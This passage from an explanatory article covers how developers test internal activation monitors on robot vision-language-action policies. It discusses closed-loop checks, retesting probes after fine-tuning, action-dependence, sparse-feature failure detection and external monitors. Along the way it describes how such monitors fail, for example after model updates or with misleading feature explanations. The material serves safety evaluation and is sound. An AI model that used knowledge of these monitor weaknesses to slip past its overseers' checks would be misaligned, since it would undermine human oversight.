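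3. **A closed-loop check.** The policy controls the robot with the monitor switched on, including in staged failures. This is usually the most expensive item. With a limit of 30 seconds per run, Cowling's 930 runs could take up to 7.75 hours of robot time, plus resetting the scene by hand. Even if a monitor catches all of 100 staged failures, its true miss rate could still be about 3%.
4. **Performance with a changed body or controller.** For our robot, this could mean bolting on the crate or making the motors respond more slowly. Developers have to modify the robot and repeat part of the closed-loop check, because recordings from the old body don't show how the new one moves.
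5. **A retest after any further training.** Developers run labelled recordings through the updated network and score the old monitor again. Computing time should be modest: Seligmann and colleagues needed about an hour to extract π0.5's features for one task. If the robot now behaves differently, it also needs new live runs.

The evidence for retesting probes after a model update comes from language models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information, then updated the models without changing the probes. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, a drop that large occurred in only 1% to 3%. In a follow-up test, realigning the hidden states without new labels repaired all 111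 outdated probes. Robot models may differ, but developers fine-tune them often enough to make retesting worthwhile.

### When action-dependence matters less

A monitor only has to work in situations that occur, so poor accuracy while reversing doesn't matter if our robot can't reverse. If the robot can reverse, developers could give the monitor the current action as an input, which would let a suitable probe succeed even on the XOR network. But the rarest manoeuvres may be emergency ones, such as backing away from someone who has fallen, when a working monitor matters most. Developers could restrict the robot to movements for which they have tested the monitor, though this would make the robot less capable.

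A monitor meant to reveal what the robot is about to do should depend on the action. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested several internal signals in π0.5 and found that the confidence of a probe for movement direction was the strongest sign of failure.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also try to identify the mistake. They split a VLA's hidden state into many features and name those that reliably accompany a fact or a decision. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. In simulation, their monitor for π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.99. On a real robot, its main version scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks. These scores were too uncertain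 to distinguish from chance, partly because the operator stopped failing runs after about two seconds.

Explanations of a model's failures and internal features should also be treated with caution. For OpenVLA, the written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. In π0.5, artificially activating a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move that way less often, so a feature can predict an action without making the robot more likely to take it.

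For other purposes, an external monitor may be better, since changes inside the policy don't affect its readings. In the simulated tests in *Progress Probes P²*, a separate vision-language model fine-tuned to judge progress did about as well as the internal probe, but took 550 milliseconds per judgement, compared with 0.026 for the probe. Another external monitor, which used only camera images, transferred poorly, and its score fell from 0.88 to 0.67 on new tasks.

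A distance sensor has an advantage over a probe for detecting people, because its reading doesn't depend on how the policy encodes a person. Even an accurate probe for "person nearby" wouldn't show that the robot will stop, since networks can hold information they don't use. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their detector alone around people. Our robot could use a distance sensor to trigger an emergency stop and an internal monitor to warn that it is about to move towards someone.
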